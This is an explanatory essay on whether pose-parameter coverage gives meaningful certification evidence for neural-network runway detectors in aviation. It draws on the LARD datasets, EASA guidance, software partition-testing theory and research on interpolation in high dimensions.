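# Whether Input-Space Coverage Can Be Meaningful for High-Dimensional Images in Aviation

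## Image inputs, operating conditions and the coverage regulators ask for

Aircraft vision systems use camera images to compute information for a pilot or autopilot, such as the position of a runway. Newer ones rely on neural networks, which are programs trained on examples instead of built from rules written by an engineer. Before an aviation regulator approves such a system, the developer has to show that it works in the conditions the aircraft will fly in. For a neural network, much of that evidence consists of images from enough different conditions and test results on those images.

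Developers usually describe the conditions with a few measured quantities, such as distance, angle and time of day, and measure how much of each quantity's range the data cover. But the network's input is an array of pixel values, often millions of them, rather than these quantities, and a great many different arrays can come from the same distance, angle and time of day. A data set can therefore cover every stated condition and still contain only a tiny part of the images those conditions allow. How much evidence such coverage provides is an open question in the certification of these systems.

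### A network for finding the runway

Landing makes a good example because its geometry is simple and researchers have published the data. Airliners can already land automatically, but the equipment is expensive for airports and slows down traffic, so crews use it only in bad weather. In good visibility the pilot still has to see the runway at a set distance. A camera and a neural network could take over part of that work. *LARD* (Landing Approach Runway Detection; Ducoffe, Carrere and colleagues, 2023) provides an open data set for this task. Most of its images are synthetic views from Google Earth Studio, which renders satellite imagery from any chosen position. The training set has 14,433 synthetic images from 32 runways at 16 airports. The test set has 2,221 synthetic images from 79 runways, plus 103 hand-labelled frames from videos of real landings.

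Six numbers describe the aircraft's pose (its position and orientation). Three locate it relative to the aiming point, a spot on the centreline 300 metres beyond the start of the runway (the landing threshold). Along-track distance is the distance to that point along the centreline, and the vertical and lateral path angles give the aircraft's height and sideways offset as angles from the same point. The other three are yaw (heading relative to the runway), pitch (nose up or down) and roll (bank). Ducoffe and colleagues gave each number a range and called the set of all poses within those ranges the generic landing approach cone. *LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026) later revised this cone.

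| Parameter | LARD | LARD 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Along-track distance | 0.08 to 3 nautical miles before the aiming point | 280 to 6,000 m before the threshold |
| Vertical path angle | −2.2° to −3.8° | −1.8° to −5.2° |
| Lateral path angle | −4° to 4° | −3° to 3° |
| Yaw | −10° to 10° | −24° to 24°; within 2,500 m, −18.5° to 18.5° |
| Pitch | −8° to 0° | −15° to 5° |
| Roll | −10° to 10° | −30° to 30° beyond 4,500 m; −15° to 15° down to 2,500 m; −10° to 10° closer in |

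The cone is the core of LARD's *operational design domain* (ODD), the stated conditions in which a machine-learning component is meant to work. Each measured condition used to describe the ODD, such as distance or roll, is an *operating parameter*. Some of LARD's conditions are yes or no. The runway must have the striped threshold marking known as a piano and must be fully visible, the aircraft must be inside the approach cone of only one runway, and the weather must be clear daylight.

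Bougacha and colleagues criticised the first version because its pose sampling produced unrealistic landings, which made it hard to judge how a model would perform in service. They also objected that it left out airports with more than one runway, which handle 80% of commercial air traffic. The new version draws on 260 of the world's busiest airports. Its images can contain several runways, and the ODD applies to each runway separately, since an aircraft can be inside one runway's cone and outside its neighbour's.

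The new cone, which the team describes as tighter, has a smaller range of lateral angles and no longer extends past the threshold. But its ranges for vertical angle, pitch and yaw are larger, as is its range for roll in the outer part of the approach. A data set that completely filled the 2023 cone would leave large parts of the 2026 cone empty. Any coverage figure therefore depends on the chosen domain, which may later be revised.

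The edge of the ODD also doesn't seem to correspond to a sharp change in the images. Bougacha and colleagues added a margin, the Extended ODD, for runways where some parameter goes beyond its range but stays within twice the limit. They trained a standard object detector with only the runways inside the ODD as targets, and in testing it still detected 4,632 of the 8,178 runways in the margin. A second detector, trained with runways from both the ODD and the margin as targets, detected 7,808.

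### From a pose to an image

Ducoffe and colleagues use two standard matrices to compute where the runway appears in each image. The extrinsic matrix, which depends on the pose, converts the known coordinates of a runway corner into coordinates (X, Y, Z) centred on the camera, with Z pointing straight ahead. The intrinsic matrix, which depends on the lens and the sensor, then places the corner at pixel column u₀ + f·X/Z and row v₀ + f·Y/Z, where (u₀, v₀) is the optical centre of the image and f is the focal length in pixels. In a sample scenario from LARD 2.0, the image is 1,024 pixels wide and the field of view is 60 degrees, so f is about 887. A runway 45 metres wide then spans about 7 pixels from 6,000 metres away and about 140 from 280 metres.

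This calculation lets the generator label its images automatically. Once someone has marked a runway's four corners on the globe, the pose and the camera determine where those corners fall in each image.

They fix very little else. The colour of the asphalt, the wear on the paint, the fields or houses around the airport, the shadows and the dirt on the lens all change the pixels, but none of them appears in the formula. For a given camera, we can write the image as x = g(p, e), where p is the pose, which has six components in LARD, and e is everything else that affects the image. The image x is a point in *pixel space*, the set of all arrays of pixel values that the camera can output. An array from LARD's training set has about 19 million values. Anything in e that is not an operating parameter is an *unmodelled factor*.

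LARD 2.0 shows that a model can succeed on some images and fail on others within the same range of poses. Bougacha and colleagues rendered the same list of poses in five programs: Google Earth Studio, two other satellite globes (ArcGIS and Bing Maps), and two flight simulators (X-Plane and Microsoft's Flight Simulator). Apart from the pictures that quality control removed, the five sets of images share their poses and differ in nearly everything else. The team trained one detector on each set, using the same architecture and settings, and tested it on all five. The X-Plane detector performed well on X-Plane images and poorly on the other four sets. Pose coverage was about the same throughout, so nobody could have predicted the failure from the pose parameters. However, the gap between two rendering programs may well be wider than the gap between two clear mornings at a real airport, and a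 detector trained on all five sets had the best average score.

### Cells, completeness and representativeness

To measure coverage, a developer divides the range of each operating parameter into intervals. A *cell* combines one interval from each parameter. In LARD, a cell might contain all poses between 1 and 1.5 nautical miles out, on a descent path between 2.8 and 3.2 degrees, near the centreline and with the wings close to level. The *images of a cell* are all the images the camera could produce under conditions in that cell. In the notation above, p stays inside the cell while e takes any value the ODD allows.

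Four intervals for each of the six parameters give 4⁶ = 4,096 cells. *Parameter coverage* is the share of cells that contain at least a required number of test examples, so a developer who requires one image per cell and fills 3,072 cells has 75% coverage. A developer can also measure coverage over pairs of parameters. Six parameters form 15 pairs, and each pair has 4 × 4 = 16 combinations of intervals, which gives 240 combinations in total. A few dozen well-chosen poses can cover all 240 while leaving about 99% of the cells empty.

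Regulators want a data set to have both *completeness*, meaning that it covers every part of the ODD that it should, and *representativeness*, meaning that it follows the distribution of conditions expected in operation. The two versions of LARD balance these requirements differently. For the first version, Ducoffe and colleagues sampered around the centre of each range with Gaussian noise, so the middle of the cone is densely sampled and the corners are sparse. For LARD 2.0, Bougacha and colleagues drew poses uniformly, ten per runway in each of three distance segments. This is better for completeness but doesn't match how airlines fly, since a pose 5 kilometres out is as likely to have 30 degrees of bank as level wings. Their generator also accepts recorded flight paths, which would give more realistic proportions but presumably very few examples of the rare poses.

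Neither set of proportions includes the scenery, which Ducoffe and colleagues had to handle separately when they designed LARD. They settled on a few hundred training images per runway. They reasoned that thousands would look so alike that a model might overfit, learning those particular runways instead of runways in general, while a few dozen would contain few edge cases and make labelling more expensive. They chose airports around the world to vary the terrain and runway surface, but they had no defined range of scenery to divide into cells and check for coverage.

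However, some properties of the image itself can be counted. *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?* (Cappi et al.) uses LARD to show how a developer can state the ODD twice, once for the whole landing system and once for the image, and turn the second statement into requirements that can be checked on the data. For example, a range of distances becomes a range of runway sizes in pixels. Ducoffe and colleagues had already run similar checks. They found few images in which the runway fills a large area, and warned that this could bias a model close to touchdown. Such checks count something closer to what the network receives, but they still reduce each image to a few numbers about the runway's outline.

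### Where the European rules stand

No binding European rule yet sets how much coverage a vision model needs. The most detailed account of what the regulator expects is a concept paper from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*. Level 1 systems assist a human and Level 2 systems work in a team with one. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* gives the publication date of Issue 02 as 6 March 2024. In the foreword, EASA calls the contents a first set of usable objectives, not definitive guidance. Developers can already use the paper to prepare for an approval, and EASA may apply parts of it to individual certification projects. EASA (2026) has also proposed an Issue 03 that adds advanced automation and further AI techniques, and is taking comments on it until 12 August 2026.

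EASA published its formal rulemaking proposal, Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. The notice proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU AI Act's chapter on requirements for high-risk systems. That chapter requires training and test data to be sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete for their intended purpose, but gives no method for measuring either. EASA's proposal is also general. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* describes its requirements, which cover data governance among other subjects, as independent of any particular technology.

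Comments closed on 10 March 2026. Bailey (2025) reported in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* that a second notice was due in 2026 to build this general framework into the regulations for each part of aviation. In September, Ryan (2026) still described the agency in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* as moving toward such domain-specific requirements. At the start of December, the notice was not on EASA's consultation list. The three notices numbered for 2026 on that list cover aerodromes, environmental standards and large aeroplanes.

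The industry standard, ED-324/ARP6983, is also late. Two standards bodies, EUROCAE in Europe and SAE in the United States, are writing it together. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page lists it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026, and the target for the supporting information and use cases is June 2027. Werner (2026) points out in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* that developers therefore have objectives from EASA but no regulatory guidance on which tools and methods to use to meet them.

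### The coverage that EASA expects

The concept paper pairs each objective with "anticipated" means of compliance, EASA's suggestions for how a developer might meet it. For completeness (item DM-07-1), EASA suggests the method of cells. The developer divides the input space into hypercubes, boxes with one dimension per operating parameter, and counts the data points in each. The granularity needed depends on the parameter, so the developer has to justify the choice. EASA presents this method as one example among several and expects case-by-case assessment with a good deal of expert judgement. It also suggests principal component analysis, which projects the data onto the two or three directions in which they vary most. An empty region in the resulting plot may indicate missing data.

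For representativeness (DM-07-2), EASA names standard goodness-of-fit tests. To check time of day with a chi-square test, for example, the developer divides the day into intervals, compares the number of images O in each with the number E expected from real traffic, and adds up (O − E)²/E. A large total indicates a poor match. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test uses the largest gap between the cumulative curve of the data and the expected one. Both tests need an expected distribution, and EASA acknowledges that reliable information about distributions in the ODD is hard to get. A data set can also match the expected distribution of each parameter separately and still have the wrong combinations, for instance if its steeply banked aircraft never appear off the centreline.

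Further objectives apply later in development, once there is a trained model:

- Under DM-08 the developer confirms that the test data cover the whole ODD, with the necessary completeness and representativeness, and reassesses the ODD itself.
- LM-12 concerns stability. The developer checks, throughout the ODD, how the output responds to expected disturbances of the input such as sensor noise.
- LM-13 concerns robustness in adverse conditions. Besides snow, fog and other edge cases, EASA wants out-of-distribution cases (inputs unlike those the model was trained on) and adversarial ones, which it defines as cases that do not come from the requirements but may still upset the model's behaviour.
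- LM-16 is a final check that verification is complete. It includes an evaluation of performance that covers all pairs of ODD parameters, and a stability check that covers the whole ODD.

If the performance item in LM-16 is read as ordinary combinatorial testing, it requires covering only the 240 pairs of conditions in the LARD example, not all 4,096 cells of the ODD. Tests that meet it could therefore miss a failure that occurs only when three conditions combine, such as a long distance, a steep bank and a large yaw. DM-08 is meant to broaden the coverage of the test data, but EASA does not quantify the "necessary level" of completeness.

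EASA calls the assessment of completeness and representativeness a prerequisite for performance on unseen data and for generalisation bounds, which are statistical limits on how far the error in operation can differ from the error seen in development. It does not treat coverage as proof that a model works. It adds that, for large neural networks, the known bounds are often too loose to be useful without an unreasonable amount of training data. Testing can provide bounds that do not depend on the model's complexity, but this requires a large separate test set.

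EASA recommends its tests for parameters such as altitude and time of day, and for simple image features such as brightness. Its most important reservation, in the passage on representativeness, is that for images such parameters alone "might be too shallow". It gives the example of backgrounds, since nobody can codify all those that may appear in a picture. In LARD, the backgrounds are the towns, fields, snow and water around the runway, which take up most of the pixels but are not described by any of the six pose parameters.

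EASA responds by adding techniques that work on the images themselves, several of them from MLEAP, an EU-funded research project that also tried such methods on real images. In earlier work, EASA and the Swiss company Daedalean proposed a function D that takes a data set and returns the probability that it comes from the right distribution. Checking D requires no labels, but it does require examples of data from the wrong distribution. The developer has to supply these examples, and they can only cover the kinds of wrong data that somebody has thought of.

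## What a covered cell establishes

In its simplest form, parameter coverage requires only one example per cell. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, define it as

r = (required cells with at least one data point) / (all required cells)

and treat coverage as sufficient only when r = 1.

Suppose a LARD test set has one image from a cell about a mile out, near the centreline, with the wings close to level, and the detector finds the runway in it. The cell now counts as covered, and we can be certain that the developer tested the model on an image from it. We also know that the model was right on that image, but only from the test result, since the coverage figure would be the same if the detector had missed the runway. A regulator would like to know whether the model is right on all the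 images in the cell. To conclude that from one image, we need some reason to think that the untested images resemble it in the ways that affect detection.

### Ordinary programs have too many inputs as well

The huge number of possible images doesn't by itself make coverage worthless, because nobody tests ordinary software on every input either. A function that adds two 32-bit numbers accepts 2⁶⁴ different pairs, about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. A computer that checked a billion pairs a second would need about 585 years to check them all.

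*The Impossibility of Complete Testing* (Kaner, 1997) describes a small program with one loop and five decision points that has about 100 trillion possible paths. It also describes an office telephone, which Kaner helped to create, that failed to clear a small piece of memory whenever a caller hung up while on hold. The phone had room for ten of these uncleared pieces and erased them all whenever it became idle. It crashed only if eleven callers hung up on hold before it was next idle and the user then tried to put a tenth call on hold. Testers could put ten calls on hold, or let a caller hang up, and see nothing wrong. Stockbrokers trying out the phone found the bug on their busiest days.

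Testers divide the inputs into classes and try a few from each, which works only if the classes match the way the program behaves. Kaner's example is a program that computes the chi-square function. It may use one formula when the number of degrees of freedom is 1, another for larger values below 100, and a third from 100 upwards. A tester who doesn't know about the third formula has no reason to test near 100.

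### The premise that a class succeeds or fails together

Goodenough and Gerhart proved in *Toward a theory of test data selection* (1975) that a properly structured test can demonstrate the absence of errors if the rule for choosing test inputs is reliable and valid. Zhu, Hall and May, in *Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy* (1997), define a rule as reliable if the program passes either all the test sets that satisfy it or none of them. They define it as valid if, for every error in the program, some test set that satisfies the rule would reveal it. If the rule is reliable, a program that passes one such test set passes them all. If the rule is also valid, one of those sets would have revealed any error, so the program contains none.

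The rule "at least one image from every cell" is valid as long as the cells fill the whole ODD, because any image on which the model fails lies in some cell, and a tester could have picked it. Reliability is much harder to achieve. It requires that, if the model has any failures, every possible choice of images includes one, which happens only if the model fails on every image in some cell. A detector that fails on one image in 100,000 in each cell does not meet this condition. With one random image from each of 4,096 cells, it would pass the whole test about 96% of the time.

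Hamlet and Taylor (1990), in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, call a class *homogeneous* if the program succeeds on all of its members or fails on all of them. If every cell were homogeneous, one image from each would show whether the program succeeds on the whole cell. But they also showed why testers can't count on such classes. For a program that sorts triangles into types, a perfect division would put the equilateral triangles that the program gets right in one class and those that it gets wrong in another. To pick a member of the second class, the tester would already have to know where the program errs. Hamlet and Taylor call this division "perfect but perfectly useless for testing". After a failure in service, someone can always say that finer classes would have caught it, but that doesn't help testers choose the classes beforehand. Zhu and colleagues report a more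 general obstacle, which Howden identified in 1976: no computable rule for choosing tests is both reliable and valid.

With hand-written code, testers have some grounds for expecting inputs in the same cell to behave alike, because inputs that take the same branch run the same instructions, though Kaner warns that different data can still give different results. Life-critical aviation software must meet a strict code-coverage criterion, modified condition/decision coverage, which requires testers to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Kuhn, Raunak and colleagues (2024) point out in *Measurements to Improve AI/ML Training Data Sets* that this criterion doesn't fit neural networks. A typical image network performs the same multiplications and additions for every image, so a single image runs practically all of its code, and testers can't use the code to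 tell which images belong together.

The operating parameters are the only remaining basis for the classes, but the X-Plane detector's failures in LARD 2.0 are direct evidence that pose cells are not homogeneous.

### When dividing the inputs beats drawing them at random

Even if the classes are mixed, dividing the inputs might still expose more failures than drawing the same number at random. Let θ be the share of all inputs on which the program fails. Then n random tests find at least one failure with probability 1 − (1 − θ)ⁿ. If class 1 has failure rate θ₁ and receives n₁ tests, and so on for the other classes, partition testing finds one with probability 1 − (1 − θ₁)^n₁ × (1 − θ₂)^n₂ × …

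Suppose a program has 1,000 possible inputs, split into a class of 900 and a class of 100, and fails on 90 of the 1,000. Two random tests find a failure 17% of the time. One test from each class finds a failure 90% of the time if all the failures are in the small class, but only 10% of the time if they are all in the large one.

Weyuker and Jeng (1991), in *Analyzing partition testing strategies*, were the first to analyse this comparison formally. Partition testing does well when some class has a high concentration of failures. It can do many times worse than random testing when the failures are thinly spread over classes that receive few tests. Chen, Tse and Yu (2001) note in *Proportional sampling strategy* that most of Weyuker and Jeng's conditions involve failure rates that the tester doesn't know in advance. The usable exception is that partition testing is never worse than random testing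 if all classes have the same size and receive the same number of tests. Chen and Yu later generalised this to classes of different sizes. Partition testing is guaranteed to be at least as good as random testing, wherever the failures are, if and only if each class receives tests in proportion to its size. In the example above, that means nine tests from the large class for every one from the small class. If all the failures are in the large class, those ten tests find a failure 61.3% of the time, against 61.1% for ten random tests, so the guarantee may have little practical value.

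One image per cell satisfies this condition only if the cells are equally large. Measured by their share of real approaches, the cells are very unequal, since airliners spend most of an approach near the centreline with their wings almost level. Chen and colleagues describe an algorithm that gives every class one test, then gives each further test to the class with the lowest ratio of tests to size. For a data set like LARD, this would achieve completeness first and then move towards representativeness.

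Hamlet and Taylor compared random testing with partition testing in simulations based on earlier work by Duran and Ntafos. As they varied the number of classes and the failure rates, random testing was always at least 80% as effective as partition testing. In one of the original cases, 32 random tests did as well as one test in each of 25 classes. Partition testing did better when failures were concentrated in classes that random inputs seldom reach. Hamlet and Taylor concluded that its advantage comes only from sampling more heavily where failures are likely, not from how homogeneous the classes are.

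They were more worried about what people infer from a test without failures. One passing test in each of 100 classes gives high confidence only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 25, since a program that fails 4% of the time would still pass 100 random tests about 2% of the time. To be 99% confident that the rate is below one in a million, a tester needs about 4.6 million passing tests, with inputs drawn at the frequencies they have in operation, and choosing the classes cleverly does almost nothing to reduce that number.

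Nair and colleagues argue in *A Statistical Assessment of Some Software Testing Strategies* (1998) that some of the earlier conclusions about the inefficiency of partition testing were wrong. Hamlet and Taylor themselves say that it is the only way to target rare catastrophic failures. That is probably the best argument for cells in aviation, because a developer who has to fill them must find or render poses that recorded landings seldom contain.

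### Covering pairs instead of cells

Filling every cell soon becomes impractical. Six parameters with ten intervals each give a million cells. Software testers often cover only combinations of a few parameters at a time. Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, define *t-way coverage* as the fraction of valid combinations of t parameter values that appear in the data. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) reviews this ratio, under the name λ-wise value combination coverage, and several related metrics. One of them, tuple density, also takes account of combinations of λ + 1 parameters.

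Pairwise coverage is the case t = 2. With ten intervals per parameter, the 15 pairs of parameters give 1,500 value pairs. One test covers 15 of them, so the developer needs at least 100 tests, and more if any value pair repeats. The same arithmetic shows what those 100 tests leave out:

| Parameters combined | Combinations | Fewest possible tests | Most that 100 tests can cover |
|---|---|---|---|
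| 1 | 60 | 10 | 100% |
| 2 | 1,500 | 100 | 100% |
| 3 | 20,000 | 1,000 | 10% |
| 4 | 150,000 | 10,000 | 1% |
| 5 | 600,000 | 100,000 | 0.1% |
| 6 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.01% |

If the model fails only for one particular combination of three values, a set of 100 tests with full pairwise coverage has at most about a one in ten chance of including that combination.

Evidence from conventional software supports stopping at small combinations. Cody and colleagues note that a limited number of interactions account for nearly all failures in such software. But people wrote that code, and the finding may not hold for a trained network. Kuhn, Raunak and colleagues stress that accidents involve several conditions at once, and cite a camera that failed to recognise a white truck.

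Cody and colleagues checked whether pairwise coverage is related to accuracy on images. They trained a network on 9,000 upright handwritten digits and tested it on digits rotated by 15 to 90 degrees. They described each image by four factors: which digit it showed, whether that digit has a closed loop, the average pixel value, and the image's place in a two-dimensional map learned by a second network. They counted a test image as covered if every pair of its factor values had appeared in the training data. At 15 degrees, the network classified 96% of the covered images correctly and 81% of the others. At 45 degrees, the figures were 49% and 18%.

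Gaps in coverage did point to harder images, but when digits were rotated 45 degrees, the network was still wrong on about half of the images that counted as covered. Coverage and error were correlated only when the factors included the learned map, because the other factors hardly change when a digit turns.

### A completeness study without images

Stefani and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) returned to full cells and tried to make them manageable. The closest earlier attempt they found, by EASA and Collins Aerospace, crossed only two categorical parameters and judged the resulting distribution by eye. Their own case study is VerticalCAS, a collision-avoidance system that advises pilots how to change their vertical speed when another aircraft comes too close. Its state consists of five variables, and it uses no camera.

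| State variable | Range | Intervals at first | Intervals kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative altitude of the intruder | −1,500 to 1,500 ft | 100 | 100 |
| Own vertical rate | −3,200 to 3,200 ft/min | 32 | 32 |
| Intruder's vertical rate | −3,200 to 3,200 ft/min | 32 | 1 |
| Time to closest approach | 0 to 60 s | 60 | 60 |
| Previous advisory | nine values | 9 | 1 |

The original intervals multiply to 55,296,000 cells. Reducing two variables, the previous advisory and the intruder's vertical rate, to a single interval each leaves 192,000, a cut of 99.7%. The team says it made both reductions because it wanted to cover the geometry of encounters. The previous advisory only keeps successive advisories consistent, and the intruder flew level in all the scenarios, so the own aircraft's vertical rate captures the relative vertical motion.

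These are large concessions. The previous advisory is part of the system's state, so the system could give good advice after one advisory and bad advice after another in the same geometry. A cell that merges all nine values of the previous advisory counts as covered in either case. Fixing the intruder's rate also means that the 192,000 cells describe a smaller domain than the declared one, in which intruders may climb or descend.

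The team then removed cells that it considered infeasible or harmless. If the closest approach is τ seconds away and the own aircraft can change height by at most 3,200 feet per minute, the two aircraft can come within 100 feet of each other only if their present height difference is at most 100 + (3,200/60)τ feet. This limit is about 633 feet at ten seconds, and beyond about 26 seconds it exceeds 1,500 feet and removes no cells. The formula is sound if the intruder flies level. The team notes that if both aircraft can manoeuvre, the formula needs the sum of their maximum rates, which would keep more cells.

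The team also removed every cell in which the aircraft are moving apart vertically, for example when the own aircraft is below the intruder and descending. This is harder to defend, because the aircraft may level off and climb, and a wrong advisory could cause this. The height limit allows for such a reversal, since it assumes that the aircraft can close the gap at its maximum rate whatever it is doing now. The interval counts imply that removing diverging encounters halves the space to 96,000 cells and that the height limit removes another 19,584, leaving the 76,416 that the team reports. Its statement that the reduction preserves all safety-relevant combinations therefore depends mostly on the more doubtful assumption, that diverging encounters can be ignored.

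The 1.97 million rows of data from the team's earlier simulations reached 6,455 of the 192,000 cells (3.36%) and 2,001 of the 76,416 (2.62%). On average, each covered cell held about 300 rows while nearly all the others held none, so the size of a data set is a poor guide to its coverage. Nobody had designed those simulations for coverage, and the team considers the main benefit to be the list of missing cells, which engineers can turn into new scenarios.

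The width of the intervals is also a matter of judgement. The team made the altitude intervals 30 feet, slightly less than the height of an Airbus A320, and used uniform widths throughout. It acknowledges that some parts of a parameter's range may matter more than others and need finer intervals.

Stefani and colleagues call coverage "necessary but not sufficient for safety". A single scenario covers a cell, whether or not the advice was right. They cite Voas's model of fault detection, in which a test has to execute the faulty part of a program, the fault has to corrupt the program's state, and the corruption has to reach the output. Covering a cell meets only the first condition. Coverage may not be necessary either, since formal methods can sometimes prove a property for a whole region of inputs without testing each part of it. The team would presumably reply that such methods often don't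 scale to deep networks.

VerticalCAS is a favourable case for cells in one respect, because its inputs are the quantities that define the cells. Once the intruder's rate and the previous advisory are fixed, two inputs in the same cell differ by at most 30 feet, 200 feet per minute and one second. By contrast, two images in the same LARD cell have similar poses but can differ in everything else.

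### Hulls, spheres and densities

Cells also have a practical drawback, since an example just inside a boundary covers the whole cell but none of the neighbouring one. Some measures avoid boundaries. Stefani and colleagues summarise a comparison by Hirschle and others of three such measures.

The *convex hull* is the smallest region without dents that contains all the data. It has a clear edge but includes any gaps in the data. With six parameters, the hull of only 64 poses, one at each corner of the domain, fills the entire domain. The hull also becomes hard to compute as the number of parameters grows.

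Another approach is to draw a sphere around each example and add up the volumes. The result depends heavily on the radius, because doubling it in six dimensions multiplies each volume by 64. With every parameter scaled from 0 to 1, 10,000 examples with a radius of 0.1 give a coverage of about 5%. A radius of 0.2 gives about 330%, because the calculation counts overlaps more than once and includes the parts of spheres outside the domain.

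Hirschle and colleagues prefer *kernel density estimation*, which places a smooth bump on each example and adds the bumps to estimate how densely the data fill each region. It scales better and shows where data are thin, but someone still has to choose the width of the bumps and decide what density is enough. All three measures also use only the parameters they are given, so changing from cells to densities does not help account for the scenery in a runway image.

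### How often a combination has to appear

The number of examples in each cell matters because a learned model may need many examples of a combination. Ordinary coverage measures record only whether a combination is present. Kuhn, Raunak and colleagues (2022), at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and other institutions, extended them to count how often each one occurs. Lanus, Lee and colleagues (2025), from NIST and Virginia Tech, explain that many faults in ordinary software are deterministic, so the combination that triggers one has to appear only once in the test set. They contrast this with a model, which learns by reinforcing its weights over repeated examples, so a combination that appears once in the training data may not influence its behaviour at all. LARD's 14,433 synthetic training images would average only 3.5 per cell across 4,096 cells.

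A single passing test says little about a cell's failure rate, because a detector that fails on half the cell's images will still pass on a randomly chosen one half the time. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 5%, a tester needs 59 passes in a row on images drawn at random from the cell. A million cells would require 59 million images, and a 5% failure rate would still be far too high for most aviation purposes.

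There is also no standard number of training examples that is enough for every cell. Lanus and colleagues varied the balance of combinations in the training data for several classical machine-learning algorithms. As the data became more uneven, performance sometimes fell and sometimes rose. Standard methods for ranking the importance of features didn't predict which imbalances would matter, and adding more data didn't always remove the effect. This was a pilot study on one data set, without deep vision networks. If the same holds for those networks, a developer can't work out from the operating parameters how many images each cell needs, and has to measure it on the model.

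## The objection from the size of the image space

No developer could afford to test more than a tiny share of the images in a single cell. The most basic objection to parameter coverage starts from this fact. Written out in steps, it runs:

1. The model computes its output from the pixel values and nothing else.
2. The operating parameters fix only a small part of the image.
3. A test set with one image per cell therefore contains almost none of the images of any cell.
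4. The model can be right on some images of a cell and wrong on others.
5. So full parameter coverage shows little about whether the model works in the ODD.

Different authors have made these points separately. EASA's remark that nobody can codify every background amounts to the second point, and Hamlet and Taylor made the fourth about ordinary programs in 1990. The first point is true of a detector like those trained on LARD, although a complete landing system may also use other instruments.

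### How many images a cell contains

A colour image of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels has 6,220,800 values, because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. With 256 levels per value, there are 256^6,220,800 possible arrays, or about 10^14,981,179. Dividing them equally among a million cells lowers the exponent by only 6, leaving about 10^14,981,173 arrays in each cell.

Many of these arrays look identical. Raising or lowering each value in one photograph by one level, or leaving it unchanged, gives about 10^2,968,000 versions that nobody could tell apart. Even if we count each such group as one image, about 10^12,000,000 images remain.

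In the formula x = g(p, e), a cell restricts the pose p but not e, which is everything else that affects the image. A runway 45 metres wide and 3 kilometres long, seen from 6,000 metres away on a three-degree descent, covers only about 90 pixels with the LARD 2.0 camera described earlier. The pose determines where those pixels are and the perspective in which everything else appears, but not what else is there. If e consisted of just 20 yes-or-no facts, such as whether the grass is dry or a lorry stands beside the runway, each pose would have 2²⁰ different images, about a million. The third step therefore doesn't depend on the astronomical count.

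The count alone is not enough to support the objection, because the same reasoning would rule out learning anything from any finite set of images, and detectors do work on images that nobody tested. A poll of 1,000 voters can be informative about 50 million if the pollster chose the 1,000 well. The objection also has to assume that we have no good reason to expect a detector to perform on untested images as it did on tested ones. Step four, which the X-Plane detector's failures support, removes the simplest reason, that a detector performs alike on all images of a cell. There could still be other reasons. For example, the new images might resemble the tested ones closely enough, or the developer might have drawn the tested ones at random.

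### New images lie outside the convex hull of the old ones

One way to make "resemble" precise is to ask whether a new image lies between the old ones. In pixel space, the convex hull of the old images contains all their weighted averages, which look like multiple exposures. A model is commonly said to interpolate when a new input lies inside the hull of its training inputs and to extrapolate when it lies outside. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) applied this definition to images in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* and found that new images almost never lie inside the hull.

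The objection starts from a theorem that Bárány and Füredi proved in 1988. It concerns N points drawn uniformly at random from a ball in d dimensions, and one more point drawn the same way. As d grows, the chance that the new point lies in the convex hull of the others tends to 1 if N is above 2^(d/2)/d and to 0 if N is below it. At 100 dimensions the threshold is about 11 trillion points. The theorem is about limits, but if we use it as a rough guide, LARD's 14,433 synthetic training images would fall below the threshold from about 39 dimensions onwards.

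Real images are not spread evenly over a ball, so Balestriero and colleagues also tested three standard collections: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR (small photographs) and ImageNet (larger photographs). They either cropped the images to a central patch or shrank them, then counted how many test images lay in the hull of the training images. The share fell exponentially as they kept more pixel values, and became negligible long before the images reached full size. It also fell when they used the features that a trained network computes from an image. With 10 of the 512 ImageNet features picked at random, 90% of test images were inside the hull, compared with 26% for 20 features and 1% for 30.

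*Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020) gives a simpler reason why this has to happen with any data set that has more dimensions than examples, as LARD does. Two points span a line and three span a plane, so 14,433 images span a flat region of at most 14,432 dimensions, while LARD's pixel space has about 19 million. A new image with any independent sensor noise will almost certainly lie outside that region. Yet in pose space, as noted earlier, the hull of 64 corner poses contains the entire domain. A developer could therefore truthfully report that all operational poses lie between tested ones, even though practically every operational image lies outside the hull of the tested images.

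Balestriero and colleagues argue that being outside the hull is no sign that a model will do badly, because image models perform very well on inputs there. Their result therefore supports the objection less than it seems to. Their paper isn't about safety or coverage, but the argument applies to coverage too. If nearly all new images are outside the hull, then both the model's successes and its failures occur there, and hull membership can't be used to tell them apart.

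Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, replied that they had looked in the wrong space. Bonnasse-Gahot took the 128-unit last hidden layer of networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and trained a second network to compress that layer's activity into a few numbers and reconstruct it from them. Four or eight numbers were enough to keep the original accuracy. In that smaller space, the great majority of test images lay inside the hull. A test image's distance from the training images predicted accuracy better than whether it lay inside the hull.

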